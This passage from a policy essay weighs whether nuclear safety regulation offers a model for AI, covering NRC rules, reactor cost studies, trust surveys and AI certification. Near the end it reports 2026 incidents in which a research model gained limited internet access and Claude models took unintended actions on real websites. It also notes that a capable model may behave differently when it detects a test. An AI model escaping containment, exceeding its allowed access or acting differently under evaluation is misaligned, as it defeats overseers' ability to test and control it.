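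The argument identifies a bad incentive but exaggerates what the rule requires. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that ALARA allows trade-offs (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). In 1975 the NRC set a limit for judging whether equipment that reduces a plant's routine releases was worth its cost, at $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten. ALARA also applies to radiation doses, while many of the expensive changes of the 1970s dealt with fires, earthquakes and broken pipes.

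The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told the Associated Press that ALARA had created a "moving target". Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that more clarity would help but had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" rather than drop the principle.

### Why costs rose in America and fell in South Korea

Reactor costs did not soar everywhere that governments imposed safety rules, which suggests that such rules do not inevitably make reactors unaffordable. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all those ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they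 fell. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argues that the original paper chose its data selectively and objects to its use of overnight costs. Overnight costs exclude interest, which hides much of the harm done by delay, as the example above shows. The Korean figures also deserve caution. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) notes that independently verified cost data from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipping checks.

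Construction times are harder to fudge than costs, however, and South Korea's have been shorter than the world median since 1990. The country had a safety regulator throughout, and it also had a state-owned utility that built similar reactors repeatedly. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* credits regulatory stability and coordinated industrial policy for much of China's success, though it finds that savings largely stop after the first several units of a design. The evidence from Asia counts against the view that safety regulation as such killed nuclear power, but it supports the complaint that American rules kept changing.

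Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, accounted for 72 per cent of the rise in the cost of an American plant between 1976 and 1987. They then modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. About 30 per cent of the increase came from safety-related interference with construction, such as inspections that interrupted work. Changes arising from research and development contributed another 30 per cent. Most of the rest came from worsening performance on site, where crews often lacked materials and tools.

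The 30 per cent figure covers only one building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total, so it does not measure regulation's share of the rising cost of nuclear power. Even for that building it is probably too low, because the researchers counted some effects of new quality-assurance rules, and the thicker steel of a newer, safer design, as research and development. Safety rules seem to have been a substantial cause of the increase, but not the only one.

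The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia suggest that settling the rules beforehand isn't enough either. The NRC approved their design and licensed construction and operation before main building work began, but the cost still rose from an estimated $14 billion to more than $30 billion. A 2009 rule requiring new reactors to withstand an aircraft impact had forced a redesign, but the builders also started with incomplete drawings. At Vogtle and an abandoned sister project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines.

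### Accidents prompt rules, and rules raise costs

About a third of the American nuclear fleet was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Delays then increased dramatically and the cost of those plants soared, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. The accident had exposed real defects, so the NRC wrote new rules, and complying with them took time when interest rates were approaching their peak. Advocates of regulation attribute the resulting losses to the accident, while critics attribute the same losses to regulation.

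Preventing the accident at Three Mile Island would almost certainly have cost less than responding to it. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling too early. They recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. Warning and training them would have been cheap. This is a good argument for rules aimed at known faults, but it doesn't justify everything the NRC required after the accident.

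The utilities drew a similar lesson, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It shares reports of mishaps and sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from rival companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

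Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because an accident at the worst plant would hurt every operator. The 1975 amendments to the Price-Anderson Act had made this partly a matter of law. If the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute.

Bhardwaj's October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, presents the nuclear industry as a model of self-regulation. Rees's history suggests that self-regulation needs a regulator behind it. INPO, the industry's own oversight body, complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism then helped force out senior executives.

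American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed to the increase, as did the end of economic regulation. Makarin and colleagues cite research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, which found that reactors became more efficient after states deregulated their electricity markets in the late 1990s. Catherine Hausman found no detectable loss of safety. Airline deregulation in 1978 had similar results.

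### Russell's figures for reactor safety

Engineers express the danger of a meltdown as a core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year of operation. In the 1980s, the NRC adopted a benchmark of one such accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Russell has said, in speaking about AI, that the nuclear standard moved from that level to one major core accident per 10 million years, but the NRC has not made that change.

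Reactor designs have changed. Makarin and colleagues put the accident rate at one per 20,000 reactor-years for older American plants and between one per 1.7 million and one per 33 million for newer designs. Russell's figure falls within the range for newer designs, but it is a designer's calculation rather than a legal requirement. The improvement went so far beyond the benchmark that the benchmark alone can't explain it.

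The figures apply to a single reactor. For a world fleet of 400, a frequency of one in 10,000 gives

400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 accidents a year,

or one about every 25 years. At one in 10 million, the interval would be 25,000 years.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at a frequency of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is two. There have been three major ones, which damaged five cores. With two expected, three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the record is compatible with the benchmark. It fits a frequency of one in 20,000 less well, since the probability of three or more accidents would then be only 8 per cent. Counting smaller early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966, would make the record worse.

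One utility might reasonably accept a one-in-10,000 risk at its own plant, but a meltdown anywhere hurts the industry worldwide, so the industry has much more reason to worry about an accident every 25 years. This is the best argument for a standard like the one Russell describes. But nobody can yet confirm the new designs' figures from experience, and, as with aircraft, the calculations depend on how well engineers have allowed for a single cause producing several failures, as when the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out the backup power of several reactors.

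### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders intended to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also required the agency to reconsider ALARA and the no-threshold model, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

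The order produced proposals more quickly than final rules. In July 2026 the NRC published a 553-page plan to overhaul licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called possibly the most consequential in a generation. In September it proposed further changes to licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. On 22 October it completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order. Companies may now support an application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has authorised, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still show that the commercial plant meets NRC requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety.

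This change should avoid duplicated work with little loss of safety. A rule announced on 12 November is riskier. It has the NRC's independent advisory committee focus its reviews on novel designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee will have more time for difficult questions, but somebody has to identify them correctly, which Boeing and the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX.

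The NRC has also proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA, but the NRC had not finished repealing it as of late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). The annual dose limits would stay at 100 millirem for the public, or about ten chest X-rays, and 5,000 millirem for workers. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told the Associated Press that if ALARA goes, the United States might need to align with the stricter international recommendation for workers, an average of 2,000 millirem a year. She has a point, because actual doses have stayed well below the American limit under ALARA, so the limit has mattered less than it would on its own.

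In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It reported that fragmented regulation and excessive caution had helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build reactors. It made 47 recommendations, including a single commission for nuclear regulation. One of its examples concerned environmental protection rather than reactor safety: the roughly £700 million cost of protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset. Within days, the government accepted the recommendations in principle and gave itself until late 2027 to carry them out. Neither country has yet completed a commercial reactor under its reformed system, and it will take years to find out whether the changes make construction cheaper.

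## Does the argument carry over to AI?

More than a billion people use AI, although few countries have safety rules written for it. This is hard to reconcile with the trust premise, which is that people will hold back from using a hazardous technology when they can't judge its safety. Advocates of regulation usually respond by citing surveys.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems and 70 per cent thought regulation was necessary, but 66 per cent used AI regularly.

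British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint survey with the Alan Turing Institute, covered 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Of these, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. In the press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Octavia Field Reid, said no barrier to AI's potential would be greater than a lack of public trust. But 40 per cent of respondents had already used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which was released only two years before, so people can evidently want more rules and still use AI without them.

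### Use rose while trust fell

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 of the countries in their study in both 2022 and 2024. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while average trust in AI at work fell slightly. Opinions on whether existing laws were adequate did not change. If distrust had been the main obstacle, adoption should have stalled.

The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23 per cent of the variation in use (0.48² ≈ 0.23). The survey also asked the 27 per cent of employees who never used AI at work why they didn't. Most said the tools were unhelpful or unnecessary for their jobs, and 12 per cent of them (about 3 per cent of all employees) said they did not trust the tools.

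The best evidence for the trust premise is a statistical model in the same study, in which institutional factors predicted trust with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for the expected benefits of AI. However, the institutional measure combines a belief that current laws are sufficient with confidence in the companies, universities and governments that use AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of law. People who already like AI may also approve of the laws and the companies.

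Distrust may matter more where people have no choice. In the British survey, 59 per cent were concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims, up from 44 per cent. Claimants can't switch to another provider, but they can complain to an MP or go to court. A public backlash could stop this kind of AI even if chatbots continued to gain users.

### Medicine and driverless cars

An advocate might reply that the argument concerns serious hazards, whereas a bad chatbot answer is usually a nuisance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that weak outside scrutiny makes it harder to use AI confidently where the stakes are high. Medicine is an obvious field in which to test that claim.

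Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, although only 52 per cent of people overall were willing to trust it. They attribute healthcare's lead partly to trust in doctors, who work in one of the most heavily regulated professions. This fits the precondition argument, but it suggests that much of the trust comes from existing medical regulation.

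Adoption data are less favourable to the argument. The American Medical Association found that 66 per cent of American doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Much of this use was for paperwork, such as drafting notes, and software for that generally needs no approval as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, but approval had not guaranteed them customers. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found that a handful of procedures, chiefly for heart disease and diabetic eye disease, accounted for most of the AI use billed in American insurance claims. Insurers' willingness to pay seems to matter at least as much as regulatory approval.

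These figures can't show what would happen if companies could sell unapproved software that diagnosed patients without a doctor, because the law forbids it. In the association's survey, 47 per cent of doctors named more oversight as the regulatory change that would most increase their trust in AI tools, so the premise may well hold for the riskiest medical uses.

Driverless cars offer a better comparison because American states regulate them differently. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Arizona required little more than a written statement from companies that their vehicles met basic conditions. California required permits, and Waymo did not open its San Francisco service to everyone until 2024. Customers used the service in both states, so strict approval was not a precondition for adoption.

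California also provides a small test of the accident claim. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had withheld video of the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024. By April 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. As with the 737 MAX, the company responsible suffered far more than the rest of the industry.

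### Can rules prompt innovation?

Even if people adopt AI without rules, rules might improve what companies invent. This claim usually rests on the Porter hypothesis, which the Harvard economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991 and developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995. It holds that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovation that partly or wholly offsets the cost of compliance. For example, a limit on emissions may lead a factory to discover that it wastes expensive chemicals. The rule should set the required result and let the company choose how to achieve it.

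Economists distinguish a weak version of the argument, in which rules stimulate some innovation, from a strong one, in which companies also end up more profitable. The weak version has better support. The standard objection to the strong version is that companies shouldn't need a law to make them adopt profitable changes, though managers do overlook savings. Russell's recall proposal needs only the weak version, because it aims to redirect research whether or not profits rise.

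*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, found evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. It examined French companies with around 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin to apply. The share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below the threshold, and companies there responded less to growth in their markets, apparently because expanding would bring them under the rules. The paper estimated that the regulations reduced innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent.

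In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps on Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones.

Neither study tests safety rules. The French regulations concern matters such as worker representation, and complying with them does not show customers whether a product is safe. The data protection law is closer to a safety rule, because users can't easily see what an app does with their information. Some of the apps that left may have been bad apps that a useful rule would remove, and the study did not put a value on the privacy that users gained. The fall in new apps is harder to reconcile with the argument, since a rule that created trust should have attracted honest developers.

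The EU AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer slightly below that threshold has the same reason to stay there as a company with 49 employees in the French study.

### What could a regulator certify?

Approval regulation needs something to test, but Russell conceded to the Senate in 2023 that "we do not know how to write down a useful safety criterion" for banning only the systems that pose an existential risk. He also admitted that nobody could specify an accepted design with reasonably guaranteed safety, as regulators can for a standard reactor. He compared existing methods of making AI models behave to a reactor that leaks continuously and often explodes.

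His answer was to begin with requirements that are necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a system should not copy itself or break into other computers, and its provider should be able to shut down every copy. A regulator could test for such behaviour now and refuse approval to any system that exhibited it, though a system might pass only because the testers had missed the fault.

Statistics can be used to estimate how much testing a stronger claim would require. If a system fails with probability *p* on each request, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. The table also assumes that people make ten billion requests a day.

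| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 |

Software has an advantage over aircraft here, because a company can run millions of tests in parallel without risking a life. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. An attacker looks for the one request in a billion that works, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. Levy and Perl also cite research in which trivial changes to the format of harmful requests switched leading models between refusal and compliance 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

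Levy and Perl complain that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk as a number, as aviation does. They want a public authority to set a maximum failure rate for a defined range of conditions, and they promote a statistical method for checking whether a system meets it. They demonstrate the approach on an automatic braking system, which suits it because engineers can define what counts as a failure. The method covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, so it would certify little about how useful a chatbot could be to a terrorist.

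Certifying the company may be more practical. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check a developer's safety claims, its security against theft and how it uses models internally. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. This admission is more credible because Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits.

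An audit of this kind is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for proof that a model is safe. Otherwise it becomes another unreliable test, like the one in the lemons example. The EU has already found it easier to pass a law than to specify the tests. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for compliance were late. The EU postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, so companies that prepared early didn't get the certainty they had paid for.

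### How AI differs from a reactor

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, strategy or international control, and those on domestic safety regulation are relatively new. The review lists several differences that researchers often cite: AI has uses throughout the economy, is software rather than a physical object, and changes quickly, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at first.

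AI models are difficult to approve because they have so many uses. A reactor has one main job, so its regulator knows roughly which failures to look for. The same AI model can write a wedding speech, advise on a drug dose and attack a computer network. Regulators can separately approve a medical product built on the model, as they do now, but the model's developer can't list every use in advance.

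A government can close a dangerous power station, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. A recall works for a model that people use through the company's servers, but not for one they have downloaded. Checks before release therefore matter more for published models than for aircraft, which a regulator can ground.

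Rapid change, however, makes the argument harder to apply to AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. If approving a model took 18 months, the time now allowed for an American reactor, the model would often be obsolete before the process finished.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because we learn something even from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't justify citing reactors as proof that approval regulation will work for AI.

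### The incidents of 2026

AI companies had several public safety failures in 2026. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training in August. According to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

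The incidents did not deter investors. Six weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It became one of the world's most valuable listed companies (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The sale went ahead despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). Comparable figures on use after the incidents are harder to find, but the buyers evidently didn't expect customers to leave.

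However, their investment is not a sign of trust. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who likened the rush to "the last plane out of Saigon" and thought people were buying because they were nervous about what AI would do next. Investment might also have been higher without the incidents, which were too small to test the accident claim because it concerns major disasters.

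*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian an AI "Chernobyl" would happen in 2026 or 2027. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, had in mind an attack on the energy system that causes a massive brownout. He thought the world could recover from it and that the shock would make leaders pay attention. He was therefore predicting that a disaster would lead to regulation, and he did not say it would end the industry.

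The accident claim gives companies a commercial reason to want rules only if the disaster is bad enough to turn the public against AI but mild enough to leave a functioning economy. Hinton told Channel 4 News that he also sees a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity. As Russell has pointed out, the fate of the industry would hardly matter in a disaster anywhere near that scale.

The claim also understates the case for regulation, because protecting other people is a stronger reason for safety rules than protecting the industry from itself. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would bankrupt it and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Its own expected loss is $10 billion, but the expected loss to others is $100 billion. Removing the risk for $30 billion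 would be a bad bargain for the company, even though it would spare the public more than three times that amount in expected losses.

Governments can also intervene suddenly without a disaster. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models, although Congress had passed no law setting safety requirements for frontier AI. Advocates of regulation can reasonably argue that a company needs to know in advance what it must demonstrate, who will decide and how it can appeal. But settled rules would not remove the government's power to act abruptly. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX even though it had a type certificate. The restriction also did not stop Anthropic's record share sale five months later. The episode supports the case for clear procedures more than it supports the claim that AI companies can't grow without them.

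### Vance, China and regulatory capture

Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". This is compatible with the precondition argument, which doesn't call for excessive regulation. His warning has some force, though, because American nuclear rules added to costs when they kept changing, often in response to accidents. AI regulators who lack an agreed test are likely to change their rules often too.

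Competition with China makes delay seem more dangerous. If American companies must wait for approval and Chinese companies need not, the technology may advance just as fast under a government that Americans trust less. But China regulates AI too. According to Levy and Perl, it has required companies to register recommendation algorithms since 2022 and to undergo security assessments for some generative AI services since 2023. This shows that pre-release checks can coexist with a competitive industry. But the rules address political speech more than accidents, so they don't show that China would match American safety rules.

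In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. If America's lead over China is only a few months, such a wait could use up much of it. Hinton was not persuaded that the fear of China getting there first justifies racing ahead.

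Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Vance had similarly said in Paris that governments should ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and a compliance department more easily than a company trying to catch up with it.

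When Sacks made the same accusation in 2025, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law that spared smaller companies, and that many of its customers were start-ups. Such an exemption protects small companies only until they grow large enough to compete at the frontier, which is when an incumbent would most want them to face extra costs. The proposed wait is harder to explain as capture, because it would hold back the company with the strongest model while its rivals caught up, unless all the leaders slowed down together. The leaders might welcome a joint slowdown for safety or to save money, so Congress would do better to judge the rules by their effect on new competitors than by their supporters' motives.
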